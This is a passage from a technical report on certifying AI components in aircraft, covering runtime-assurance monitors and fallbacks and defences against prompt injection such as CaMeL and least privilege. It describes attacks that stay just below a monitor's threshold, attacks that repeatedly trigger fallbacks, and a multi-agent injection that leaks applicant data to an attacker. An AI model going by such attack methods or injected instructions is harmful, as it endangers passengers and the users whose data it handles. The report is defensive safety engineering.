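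The argument about effective use is better because it ties the product's approval to what an attacker can achieve. Under the argument about recorded flaws, a manufacturer could sell a product that strangers can easily turn against its owner, as long as nobody had filed a report. Until a court or the Commission settles the meaning, a cautious manufacturer would rely on containment and keep the argument about recorded flaws as a fallback.

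Aircraft equipment certified under the EU's aviation law avoids this problem because the Cyber Resilience Act exempts it. A tablet app that reads notices to pilots but is not certified as part of an aircraft could still fall under the Act, even if it did the same job as Example B.

Since 2023, American law has required manufacturers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to plan regular updates for "known unacceptable vulnerabilities". The word "unacceptable" implies that some known vulnerabilities are acceptable. In its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to assess how exploitable a weakness is, as in aviation, instead of estimating the probability of an attack from past records. If the design only partly mitigates a known vulnerability, the manufacturer must treat it as a foreseeable risk and consider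 further controls, or tell users about it so that they can manage it.

Both laws rely heavily on updates, and this is where they fit AI worst, because retraining a model against last month's attack does not remove the weakness behind it. An update plan is still useful because it shortens the time each attack works, but it cannot justify approving the product.

### The case for refusal

The rules allow a regulator to approve an AI component with a known weakness, but some pilots think it should mostly refuse. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that human operators must remain the only decision-makers. It considers "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can understand or track, unsuitable for safety-critical use. It also holds that AI must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and that calling a system "AI" does not justify understanding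 or controlling it less.

Opacity and vulnerability to attack are different problems. Opacity makes failures hard to predict, because engineers who cannot tell why a network misplaced a runway will struggle to say when it will do so again. Engineers understand every step inside a satellite-navigation receiver, yet a spoofer can still make it report a false position. A network that nobody understands can do little harm if it controls only a reading light. Regulators certified the receiver even though it can be spoofed, so the demand for equal standards can also support certifying a network with a known weakness.

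A stronger argument for refusal than opacity is that the regulator knows these components have a serious flaw, whereas with ordinary equipment it can at least hope that none remains. It also cannot say when the flaw will be fixed or how capable attackers will be in ten years, and the aircraft may fly for thirty. This is a reason to refuse uses that cannot tolerate the remaining risk, which plainly include Example A without added protection. David C gives the same advice for language models.

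Supporters of approval often reply that regulators already license people, whose decisions are opaque and who can be deceived. Nobody can trace a pilot's decision to individual brain cells. Examiners test how pilots perform, licences limit what they may fly, and procedures and second opinions catch many of their mistakes. False radio calls can deceive controllers, and forged documents can deceive mechanics, yet aviation is very safe. The Aerospace Industries Association similarly observes that AI may take over work that people do today, and that this work has no certified software because training and licensing those people provides the assurance.

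The reply refutes the argument that a decision-maker should be disqualified merely because it can be deceived, since that would also disqualify every airline pilot. It does not show that a licence-style test would be enough for a model, because copies of a model, unlike people, do not differ from one another.

Suppose 200 flights receive the same misleading notice in one morning. If the crews read it without AI, and each independently has a 5% chance of believing it, about ten crews will believe it. The other 190 or so will notice something odd, and some will report it. The chance that all 200 crews believe it is practically zero.

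Now suppose that 200 copies of the notice reader read it instead. If the attacker has to guess at wording that has a 5% chance of working on the model, the attack still affects ten flights on average, but nineteen times out of twenty it affects none, and the twentieth time it can affect all 200. An attacker with a copy of the model does not have to guess. They can try thousands of wordings in private and send only one that works, which nobody can do with a pilot. The regulator then cannot use the 5% figure to predict whether an attack will succeed.

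These figures exaggerate the contrast a little. Each copy processes the notice alongside a different flight plan, and many language models generate text partly at random, so an attack might work on 120 copies instead of 200. People are also less independent than the example assumes, as the widespread mistake about deselecting GPS showed. And a properly worded notice of a runway closure that never happened would deceive nearly every crew and every copy, since neither can see the runway. The comparison with people works fairly well for plain lies like this, but not for attacks that exploit a quirk of the model, such as an injected instruction that any pilot would find absurd.

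People also learn from each other's mistakes faster. An airline can warn its pilots about a trick the same afternoon. A model that isn't allowed to learn in service will stay vulnerable to the trick until its developers have retrained it and taken the new version through the change process, though the operator could switch it off in the meantime. Once the new version is ready, having identical copies is an advantage, because they all improve at once.

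A regulator can account for this without refusing every such component. It can treat all copies of a model as a single element that fails everywhere at once. A second copy then gets no credit for checking the first, just as two computers running the same faulty program get none today. EASA already asks applicants who duplicate a function to ensure that the two versions' errors are uncorrelated. Two different networks trained on similar pictures may not meet that requirement.

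The severity grades also need attention, because they describe the effect on one aircraft and the people in it. One needless diversion is minor, but if a single notice sends 200 aircraft towards the same few airports within an hour, controllers may run out of room and some crews may run low on fuel. No assessment of a single aircraft would predict this. An applicant for Example B should therefore have to grade the effect of the same wrong proposal reaching the whole fleet at once.

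## Monitors and fallbacks that bound a fooled component

An aircraft can use a neural network's output without relying on it to be correct if conventional equipment checks the effect of that output and can take over in time. In this arrangement, called runtime assurance, a monitor checks the network's proposed action, and a fallback takes control if the action fails the check. Engineers can develop the monitor and the fallback to ordinary aviation standards, provided both are much simpler than the network.

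### From Simplex to an aviation standard

Runtime assurance grew out of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others proposed in 1998 for upgrading control software while it was running. Sha set out the general argument in a 2001 article. Foo's slides on that article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, summarise its main conclusion that a simple, dependable core for critical functions matters more to a system's reliability than building several different versions of everything.

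Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items on a list, but not add, delete or change any. A short routine then checks in one pass that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is therefore correct even if an attacker wrote the fast program.

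Checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it, but often nobody can tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha proposes checking instead whether the aircraft could still recover after obeying the command. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest without checking whether they are right. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has elaborate normal flight-control software and a simpler secondary version based on the older 747's. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary software can keep it stable.

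ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned the idea into a standard for drones in 2017. The active edition is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known by its number, F3269. ASTM expects that it may also suit some parts of crewed aircraft. The standard surrounds an unassured component with four assured parts:

- an input manager, which checks incoming data for impossible or inconsistent values before the other assured parts use them;
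- a safety monitor, which watches the component's output, the aircraft's behaviour or both;
- a switch, which passes on commands from exactly one source at a time, chosen by the monitor;
- one or more recovery functions, which are the fallbacks.

Designers must work out where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and where a fallback can keep the aircraft safe, and allow the component to operate only where both conditions hold. If a monitor works at every height but the fallback needs 10 metres of height to climb away, the component must not be in control below 10 metres.

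US Air Force F-16s already use a form of runtime assurance. Their automatic ground collision avoidance system leaves the pilot in control until a crash is imminent, then flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back. The unassured component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system contains no machine learning, but *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers such as neural networks.

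### Partitioning

A monitor is useless if the component can disable it. A network that runs on the same computer might overwrite the monitor's memory or use up the processor time it needs. Partitioning prevents both: the operating system gives each program a region of memory that no other program can write to and fixed slots of processor time that no other program can take. If the network crashes or runs too long, the monitor still runs on schedule. Sha suggests going further and building the trusted part directly into a programmable chip, where faults in the operating system cannot affect it.

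An attacker who can only change what the camera sees would struggle to crash a neighbouring program. Partitioning matters more for a language model, because an attacker's text can make it produce very long output and keep the processor busy.

Partitioning does not stop a wrong answer from reaching the autopilot, because the answer travels through the proper channel. It could reach the monitor the same way, so *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) calls for assurance that no failure of the AI can cause the monitor to fail. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by engineers from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and other organisations, also recommends separate sensors, interfaces, power and computing resources for the monitor and fallback.

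### Sharing assurance between parts

SAE International's ARP4754B, the 2023 standard for developing aircraft systems, has rules for dividing assurance between independent parts. If a catastrophic failure condition can occur only when at least two parts go wrong, the applicant can develop one part to level A, or two parts to level B, with any others no lower than level C. For a hazardous condition, each level drops by one step. The parts must be independent enough that a single mistake in the requirements or design cannot affect them both.

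The option with two level B parts is a poor choice for a network and its monitor. It relies on errors in the two parts being unlikely to coincide, but an attacker can make the network wrong at will, which leaves a single level B part to prevent the crash. The monitor and fallback should both be at level A. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the standard, reaches the same result more directly by giving the assured parts whatever level the component's job would otherwise require.

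Under ARP4754B the network would still have to reach level C, whereas ASTM allows a component with no recognised assurance. Level C may be feasible for some networks. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel assign levels to a hypothetical network that reads airport signs through a camera. It is level D if it only reads the signs aloud to a pilot, level C if it can brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, and level B or A if a pilotless aircraft steers by it. An applicant for Example A would want to move its detector down this scale in the same way, because EASA's planned limit on criticality rules out a network at level A.

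### The switching rule

A monitor protects the aircraft if it accepts an action only when the fallback can recover from every state the action can lead to before the next check.

A state here means the aircraft's position, speed, heading and anything else that affects where it can go next. A state is recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, can keep the aircraft within its safe limits from then on. Let R be the set of recoverable states, x the present state and a the proposed action. Let T be the time until the next check, plus the time the fallback needs to take over. The monitor accepts the action if

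Reach(x, a, T) ⊆ R

where Reach(x, a, T) is the set of all states that the aircraft could pass through in that time.

If the aircraft starts in a recoverable state, it stays in one. An accepted action leaves it recoverable at the next check and for long enough afterwards to switch to the fallback. If an action is rejected, the fallback takes control while recovery is still possible. This argument doesn't depend on why the component proposed the action, so it also holds when an attacker controls the component completely.

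ASTM separates the threshold that triggers the fallback from the outer bounds of the safe area, because a monitor that waited until the aircraft reached those bounds would act too late. If the aircraft crosses the outer bounds, the protection has failed.

R can be difficult to compute. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, calculate it in advance using mathematical functions that bound the recoverable states. Mehmood (2021) describes a method that does not need all of R. Before the monitor accepts an action, the fallback plans a complete sequence of commands for the state that would follow. If the monitor finds that plan safe, it accepts the action and stores the plan. Otherwise, the aircraft carries out the plan stored at the previous step.

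The rule assumes that the monitor has the exact current state. If its sensors can't determine that state exactly, the rule has to hold for every state consistent with their measurements. The rule provides no guarantee if an attacker can falsify those measurements.

### A monitor for the runway detector

Suppose the designers of Example A want to keep the aircraft within 20 metres of the runway's centreline or its extension during the last part of the approach. On a runway 60 metres wide, an airliner that touches down 20 metres off centre still has its wheels on the pavement.

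Conventional software caps the sideways speed at 5 m/s, whatever position the detector reports. The monitor gets its own position estimate from sources other than the camera. The fallback takes effect half a second after the monitor triggers, including the wait for the next check. It uses inertial sensors to slow the sideways movement at 2 m/s² and break off the approach.

In the worst case, the aircraft is moving outwards at full speed when the monitor triggers. It drifts 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 metres during the delay and another 5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 6.25 metres while the fallback stops it. The total is 8.75 metres, so the monitor must act at 20 − 8.75 = 11.25 metres from the centreline. In general, for a limit L, speed cap v, delay τ and deceleration a, the trigger distance is

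L − vτ − v²/(2a)

| Design | Drift during the delay | Drift while stopping | Trigger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 2.5 m | 6.25 m | 11.25 m |
| Delay of 1 s | 5 m | 6.25 m | 8.75 m |
| Speed cap of 3 m/s | 1.5 m | 2.25 m | 16.25 m |
| Speed cap of 7 m/s | 3.5 m | 12.25 m | 4.25 m |
| Fallback slows at only 1 m/s² | 2.5 m | 12.5 m | 5 m |

Any error in the monitor's own position estimate also reduces the trigger distance. If that estimate can be wrong by 3 metres, the original design must trigger at 8.25 metres. A very short trigger distance is impractical because gusts would often push a healthy aircraft past it.

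The deceleration figure assumes an undamaged aircraft. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system responds, and the original Simplex design may then stop working. If damage halved the fallback's deceleration, an aircraft whose monitor triggered at 11.25 metres would end up 26.25 metres off centre.

The attacker can still cause any error that stays within the monitor's threshold. A pattern that shifts the apparent runway by 11 metres never triggers the monitor, and the aircraft lands 11 metres off centre. The applicant has to grade that landing too, including in a strong crosswind.

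This monitor would also miss an aircraft that is on the centreline but too low, such as the one flying 21 metres too low in the earlier example. The monitor can get the height from a radio altimeter, but it also needs the distance to the runway to calculate what the height should be. A ground beacon can supply the distance, but international standards allow an error of about 370 metres. On a 3-degree path, that is 19 metres of height, almost as much as the error the monitor is supposed to catch. Satellite navigation is accurate enough unless it is being spoofed.

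### What the monitor and fallback have to achieve

The chance of an accident caused by an attack is the product of three probabilities: that somebody attacks, that the attack fools the component, and that the monitor or fallback then fails. Nobody can defend a small figure for the first or guarantee one for the second, so a cautious applicant sets both to 1, which assumes a successful attack on every flight. The monitor and fallback then have to meet the whole safety target by themselves.

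Suppose the monitor misses a fooled detector with probability 4 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, and the fallback fails when needed with probability 6 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. Their combined failure rate is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. This just meets the limit for a major failure condition, but it is 100 times the limit for a hazardous one and 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one.

An applicant who ignored attackers could calculate a much lower failure rate for the same equipment. If the network made a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, independently of everything else, multiplying 10⁻⁴ by 10⁻⁵ would give 10⁻⁹, which seems to meet the catastrophic limit. That may be a fair estimate for ordinary flying, but an attacker removes the factor of 10⁻⁴.

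If the applicant assumes that the network is already giving wrong answers, one broken monitor is enough to cause a crash, which violates the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Example A would therefore need at least two independent monitors, or one that hands control to the fallback whenever it breaks, and the fallback would need a backup too. If two independent sets of monitor and fallback each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, both would fail at about 10⁻¹⁰. That multiplication is valid only if the attacker cannot defeat both sets by the same means, and it covers only random hardware failures. Engineers do not assign failure rates to software, so confidence in the programs would depend on their assurance levels and on the two sets using substantially different software.

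How often the monitor is tested also matters, because it can break without anyone noticing. Suppose an aircraft makes five two-hour flights a day and its monitor breaks at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the crew test the monitor only in the morning, the average chance that it is broken at landing is 6 × 10⁻⁵. With an attack on every landing, that means 3 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per flight hour. If the monitor instead tests itself at the start of each six-minute approach, the accident rate falls to 5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

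### Demonstrations with faulty networks

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the real system closest to Example A, a Collins Aerospace demonstration of steering an aircraft on the ground. A network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline of a runway or taxiway. Three conventional monitors made their own estimates from GPS, ordinary image processing and inertial sensors, and the software relied on whichever it rated most accurate. The system let the aircraft continue, slowed it down or stopped it, depending on where it was and where it would come to rest if it braked. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to improve its estimate.

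*Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, by Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues, reports a simulation in which engineers deliberately used badly trained networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and maintained safety. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests of similar technology, in which onboard software commanded manoeuvres in response to safety hazards.

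*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration with Boeing in which a neural network and a conventional program each planned a way to avoid another aircraft. Assured software predicted where both plans would lead and chose between them. The team again included a deliberately defective network. A separate mathematical analysis of Boeing's network showed that in some situations the network did not turn away from an approaching aircraft even at the minimum distance.

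A deliberately bad network is a reasonable stand-in for a fooled one, since a monitor has to handle wrong output whatever the cause. But an attacker would choose errors that stay just below the monitor's threshold, and would attack the monitors too. A few demonstrations also cannot establish a failure rate near 10⁻⁵ per hour.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) offers a much stronger guarantee for a simpler task. Its collision-avoidance system starts from a table that lists the right advice for every combination of a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. The full table would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory, and current flight computers have about half a gigabyte at most. A small network can reproduce most of the table in far less space. The researchers ran their networks on every entry and stored the entries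 the networks got wrong in a list of exceptions. The software checks this list first and runs the network only if the list has no matching entry.

| System | Inputs the networks got right | Size of networks | Size of exceptions list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal avoidance | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| Vertical avoidance | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The network and the list together always give the table's answer, so there are no misclassified entries for an attacker to find. By the working definition used here, the combined system has no irreducible weakness to adversarial examples. A forged report of an approaching aircraft could still cause a needless manoeuvre, but the original table would give the same advice.

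The guarantee holds only for the table's entries. The software rounds real measurements to the nearest entry, and Christensen and colleagues leave proofs about the values in between to future work. They also used simplified systems. One part of their horizontal system has 53,792 entries, while they estimate that a part of the full system would have about 1.2 billion. A runway detector could receive vastly more images than that, too many to check one by one.

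### A monitor that shares the camera

A pattern on the ground can fool both the network and its monitor if they both use the camera. A second camera of the same kind doesn't help, because it captures the same pattern.

In the taxiing demonstration, all three monitors depended on the image, so a painted false line could corrupt all three estimates. One monitor found the centreline by ordinary image processing, which a false line might fool more easily than it would fool the network. The system also used that monitor's estimate to correct the GPS position, and took the starting point for the inertial estimate from either GPS or the image. This design was sensible for catching the errors of a badly trained network, because the conventional image processing would still be right, but it would be a poor defence against someone painting false lines. The flight computers that rejected good ground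 beacons during spoofing had a similar hidden dependence on GPS.

An applicant can look for such dependences by tracing each of the monitor's inputs to its origin, including starting values, corrections and the logic that chooses between sources. Every path that starts from something the attacker can influence weakens the claim that the monitor is independent.

Some designs use a confidence score to decide when to trust the network. In the taxiing demonstration, one monitor checked whether the image resembled the training data. *GURU* (2026) warns that such uncertainty estimates get worse when the data differ from the training data, which is when an independent check matters most. An attacker can also search for a pattern that fools the network while keeping the score high. Adaptive attacks on language models have already defeated most of the separate detectors tested against them. A confidence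 score can give useful early warning of fog or a dirty lens, but an applicant should not count it as protection against attack.

### No safe fallback

During taxiing, the fallback can stop the aircraft. But an aircraft stopped on an active runway is in other aircraft's way, and the Collins engineers designed their system to avoid unnecessary stops. During an approach, the fallback can have the aircraft climb away, but the aircraft then has to land elsewhere or by another method.

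A planner can help by choosing only paths from which an aircraft can still reach a safe area, as *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes. In one simulation, the paper's controller abandoned a landing and flew the aircraft into open space. The method also calibrates its monitor on recorded failures, so that the chance of missing a failure stays below a chosen limit δ. Unless it has more than 1/δ − 1 recorded failures, the monitor raises the alarm constantly. For a limit of 10⁻⁵, it needs about 100,000. The guarantee also assumes that future failures resemble the recorded ones, but an attacker can deliberately cause failures that don't.

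The worst case is an aircraft that is short of fuel, with fog at every airport within reach and no way to find a runway except the detector. The monitor may correctly reject the detector, but the fallback then has no way to land the aircraft safely. Under ASTM's rule, the detector should never be in control in such conditions. In practice, the crew would have to plan every flight with an airport where they could land without the detector, which removes some of the benefit of having it. Schweiger and colleagues report that when Airbus flight-tested a network that finds the runway, safety pilots were on board and ILS was available as a backup.

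### Outputs that only perception can check

AVSI's engineers doubted whether anyone could tell in flight that a network had misclassified an image. A requirement such as "correct 93% of the time" describes performance over many images, so a monitor cannot use it to judge a single one. To check an image directly, the monitor would have to recognise what is in it, which is the problem the network was supposed to solve. If engineers use another network for this, they cannot fully assure the monitor either. Voting among several networks has the same difficulty, because nobody knows how to make them independent enough.

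The monitor can check the consequences instead. For a network that identifies obstacles, AVSI suggests checking only that the aircraft keeps a safe distance from every object, however the network classifies it. This works if another sensor can detect the object, but a small aircraft without a transponder may be visible only to the camera. If an attacker hides that aircraft from the network, the monitor has no other data to reveal the miss. An applicant could then claim no more safety than its own aircraft would have with the network switched off.

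The runway detector is an easier case because other instruments can also measure position. The network can still be useful when the monitor already has a position, because it may be able to guide the aircraft to within a metre or two, while the monitor only has to detect an error of about 11 metres.

This justification fails during spoofing or jamming if the monitor relies on satellite navigation. The applicant would then have to give the monitor another source, such as an inertial position the crew had checked before the interference began, and stop using the detector once that position had drifted too far. The notice reader in Example B has no position to measure, so it has to be protected mainly by limiting what the model is allowed to do.

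### Attacks that trigger the fallback

An attacker who cannot crash the aircraft may settle for stopping it from landing. Any pattern that makes the detector badly wrong will trigger the monitor, and the aircraft will break off its approach as designed. Improving the monitor does not prevent this attack, and making it more sensitive makes the attack easier. The sign reader that Dmitriev and colleagues describe would have a similar problem, because someone could stop an aircraft by holding up a fake "do not enter" sign, although the pilot can override the brakes.

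A single abandoned approach is routine, but repeated ones use up fuel. Airliners must normally plan to land with enough fuel left for 30 minutes of flight, and another attempt might take 15 minutes, so two more attempts at the same runway could exhaust that reserve. Controllers could also have many aircraft with the same detector circling at once.

ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent frequent switching between the component and the fallback. These instructions are not enough when there is an attacker, because the alarms are genuine and their rate depends on the attacker. ASTM also allows the monitor to return control to the component once the component behaves acceptably again. This is sensible after a passing glare, but during an attack it lets the attacker switch the system back and forth.

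In Example A, the monitor should lock out the detector for the rest of the approach after a single rejection. The crew should use another method for the next attempt or go to another airport. If the aircraft reports each rejection automatically, the airline can tell its other crews not to use the detector at that runway until somebody has inspected the ground.

The applicant must also grade the fallback's own effects. If it assumed a successful attack on every flight here too, even a minor condition would occur far more often than its reference value of about 10⁻³ per hour, and almost no fallback could pass. That assumption denies the network any credit for resisting attack, but it does not predict how often attacks will happen. For the fallback's effects, the regulator can use the ordinary security method to weigh the severity of an abandoned approach against the difficulty of causing one.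 Causing one is easy, so an abandoned approach must never be worse than a nuisance. This requires every aircraft to arrive with enough fuel and another way to land.

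## Limiting what a manipulated language model can do

The runway detector in Example A outputs a position, which a monitor can compare with readings from other instruments. The notice reader in Example B outputs text, and no instrument measures whether a sentence is right. Engineers also cannot examine every possible text in advance, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different 100-token messages. They therefore have to limit what the text can do after the model writes it.

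### Least privilege and information-flow control

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs for its job. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in their principles of computer security in 1975. The notice reader needs to read notices and the flight plan and display suggestions on a screen. It doesn't need to write to the flight computer or send radio messages, so engineers should leave those connections out. An attacker who controls the model's output can then use only the few permissions the model has.

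Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. An office assistant may need to read its user's private mail and to send mail. With both permissions, it can send the private mail to a stranger. The user needs both functions, so the protection has to control which information reaches which action.

Information-flow control provides rules of this kind. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what AI agents do, dates the idea to work by Dorothy Denning in 1976. An agent is a language model that can take actions through other software, which developers call tools. Under information-flow control, ordinary software gives every value a label that records where the value came from and who may read it. When a program computes a new value z from x and y, it combines their labels:

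Sources(z) = Sources(x) ∪ Sources(y)

Readers(z) = Readers(x) ∩ Readers(y)

z counts as coming from everyone who supplied x or y, and only people who may read both x and y may read z. Before a value reaches a sensitive action, the software checks the value's label and refuses the action if the label breaks a rule.

Suppose a proposed route depends on the airline's flight plan and on a notice from outside, so its label lists both sources. If the rule for the flight computer allows only values from the airline and the pilots, the software refuses the route, even if the route looks sensible and nobody has recognised an attack in the notice.

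### Planning before reading

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", applies both ideas to language-model agents. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split an agent into two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a user who wants an assistant to find Bob's email address in a channel of messages and tell him about a meeting at three o'clock. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

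1. **Plan.** A planning model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but none of the messages. It writes a short program that fetches the messages, asks a second model for Bob's address and sends Bob the text.
2. **Run.** An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program. Only the interpreter can use the tools.
3. **Read.** The second model reads the messages. It has no tools and must answer in a set form, in this case an email address. The interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the planning model.
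4. **Label.** The interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of each value, and values computed from it inherit those labels.
5. **Check.** Before each use of a tool, a short policy program examines the tool, the values going into it and their labels, and allows or refuses the action.

An attacker might post a message telling any AI that reads it to forward the whole channel to a stranger. The second model may try to follow that instruction, but it can only return an email address. The planning model never receives the message, so the plan stays the same.

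The attacker can still make the second model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. A policy that blocks sending anything to addresses taken from untrusted sources would stop this. But Bob's real address comes from the same messages and is also labelled untrusted, so the policy would block the user's legitimate task too. The system has to get addresses from a trusted source, such as a staff directory, or ask the user to confirm each one.

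Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks and 35 attacker goals. In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

### What a fixed plan leaves open

When a plan contains choices, an attacker can influence them. If the plan is to propose another airport when a notice reports a closed runway, a false notice will trigger that proposal. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. The attacker can choose among the actions already in the plan but cannot add new ones.

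A stricter standard, noninterference, requires that changes to the untrusted text never change what the system does. The notice reader could not meet this standard and still be useful, because notices are supposed to change routes. Its designers have to decide exactly how much influence a notice may have and build that exception into the rules.

The labels can also be wrong. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter does not label an assignment that it never runs. For example, a plan might first record a runway as open and change this to closed only if a notice mentions a closure. If an attacker removes the closure from the notice, the second step never runs. The runway stays recorded as open, with a trusted label, even though the attacker determined the result.

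Agents that are each protected can also become vulnerable when they are connected. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each using CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague called Julie, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents handled the database text as data. The coordinator then included its summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and planned two messages, one to Julie and one to the attacker.

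Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that in any system where agents can freely pass results to one another and at least one tool returns untrusted text, some user request will let that text change another agent's plan. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, with 949 attacks per model and configuration. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

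| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These results come from CaMeL without any policies, so they measure only the benefit of fixing the plan in advance. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may only mean the attacks were too weak. The low figure for Flash Lite may partly reflect the model's limited ability, since it completed only 28% of the tasks when not under attack. Multi-CaMeL's zeros are more trustworthy than GPT-5.5's because there is an argument that this kind of attack cannot work against it. But that argument depends on the labels being correct, and multi-CaMeL inherits the labelling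 fault that Garby and colleagues found.

CaMeLoT, the 2026 extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a plan before any of it runs. It converts the plan into a diagram of every possible order of its steps. A program called a model checker then looks for a path that breaks a rule, such as "never disconnect a computer without approval". If it finds one, the planning model gets that path and tries again. CaMeLoT handles loops conservatively, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

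In an aircraft, engineers could go further and remove the planning model. An office assistant needs one because each request is different, but the notice reader does the same job before and during every flight. Engineers can therefore write its plan once, review it and develop it to whatever assurance level the job requires. The model that reads the notices would then be the only unassured part.

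### Six ways to restrict an agent

CaMeL is one of several designs with the same purpose. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* they ask which narrower agents developers can make safe. They describe six patterns based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, nothing in that text should be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

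| Pattern | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model may only pick from a fixed list of actions, and never sees the results | Cause a wrong choice from the list, if the attacker can write in the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model may not add or change actions after it starts reading outside text | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
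| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document may not see the others or use tools, and its answer must fit a narrow form | Cause a wrong answer about that document |
| Dual model | The model with tools may not see outside text, only a name that stands for it | Corrupt the text behind the name |
| Code, then execute | As for "plan, then execute", with a full computer program as the plan | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
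| Context minimisation | The model may not see the user's request when it writes the reply | Influence the first step, before the system deletes the request |

The last column shows that permitted actions can still do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that tidies a user's files and may use only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An attacker can use these commands to find confidential files and move them to a public drive. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on using CaMeL in businesses, similarly notes that if a program is isolated from most of a computer but may still send email, an attacker can get data out in an ordinary-looking message.

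Narrowing the actions a model can take works better than adding more prohibitions. An attacker can do far less with "move this file into one of the user's eight tax folders" than with "move this file". For the notice reader, the map-reduce pattern is the most useful of the six because it stops one notice from affecting how the model reads another.

### A proof that holds for any output

All these designs depend on ordinary software to enforce the restrictions, and that software may contain bugs. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) shows how to prove that the software enforces the restrictions whatever the model does.

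The engineers first list every kind of action that the software will accept from the model. They then write a policy and use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to show that the software never breaks it. Dafny treats the model as an unknown that may return any action on the list at any time. Let s be the state of the software, a the model's action, e the resulting effect on the outside world and s′ the next state. The policy Π is a condition on these four things, and the proof establishes that

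Π(s, a, e, s′) holds for every reachable s, every a, and every e and s′ that can follow.

If the software rejects an action, e is "no effect". The proof doesn't depend on the model's training, ability or intentions, so it remains valid even if an attacker controls the model completely. The switching rule for physical monitors likewise has to work for every proposed action.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that, in a simplified description of the software, the policy holds at the start and no action can lead from an acceptable state to a violation. The second shows that every step of a more detailed description matches a permitted step of the simplified one, so the policy also holds for the detailed description.

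Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small program for building agents, with four kinds of action. They proved that an agent could read files only inside one folder, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny checked each part of the proof in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Moon and Varshney describe the proof as the first of its kind for agent software.

A certifier would want separate evidence for each of the assumptions behind it:

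- **No other way out.** Every effect the model can have on the outside world must pass through the verified software. A forgotten network connection would make the proof irrelevant.
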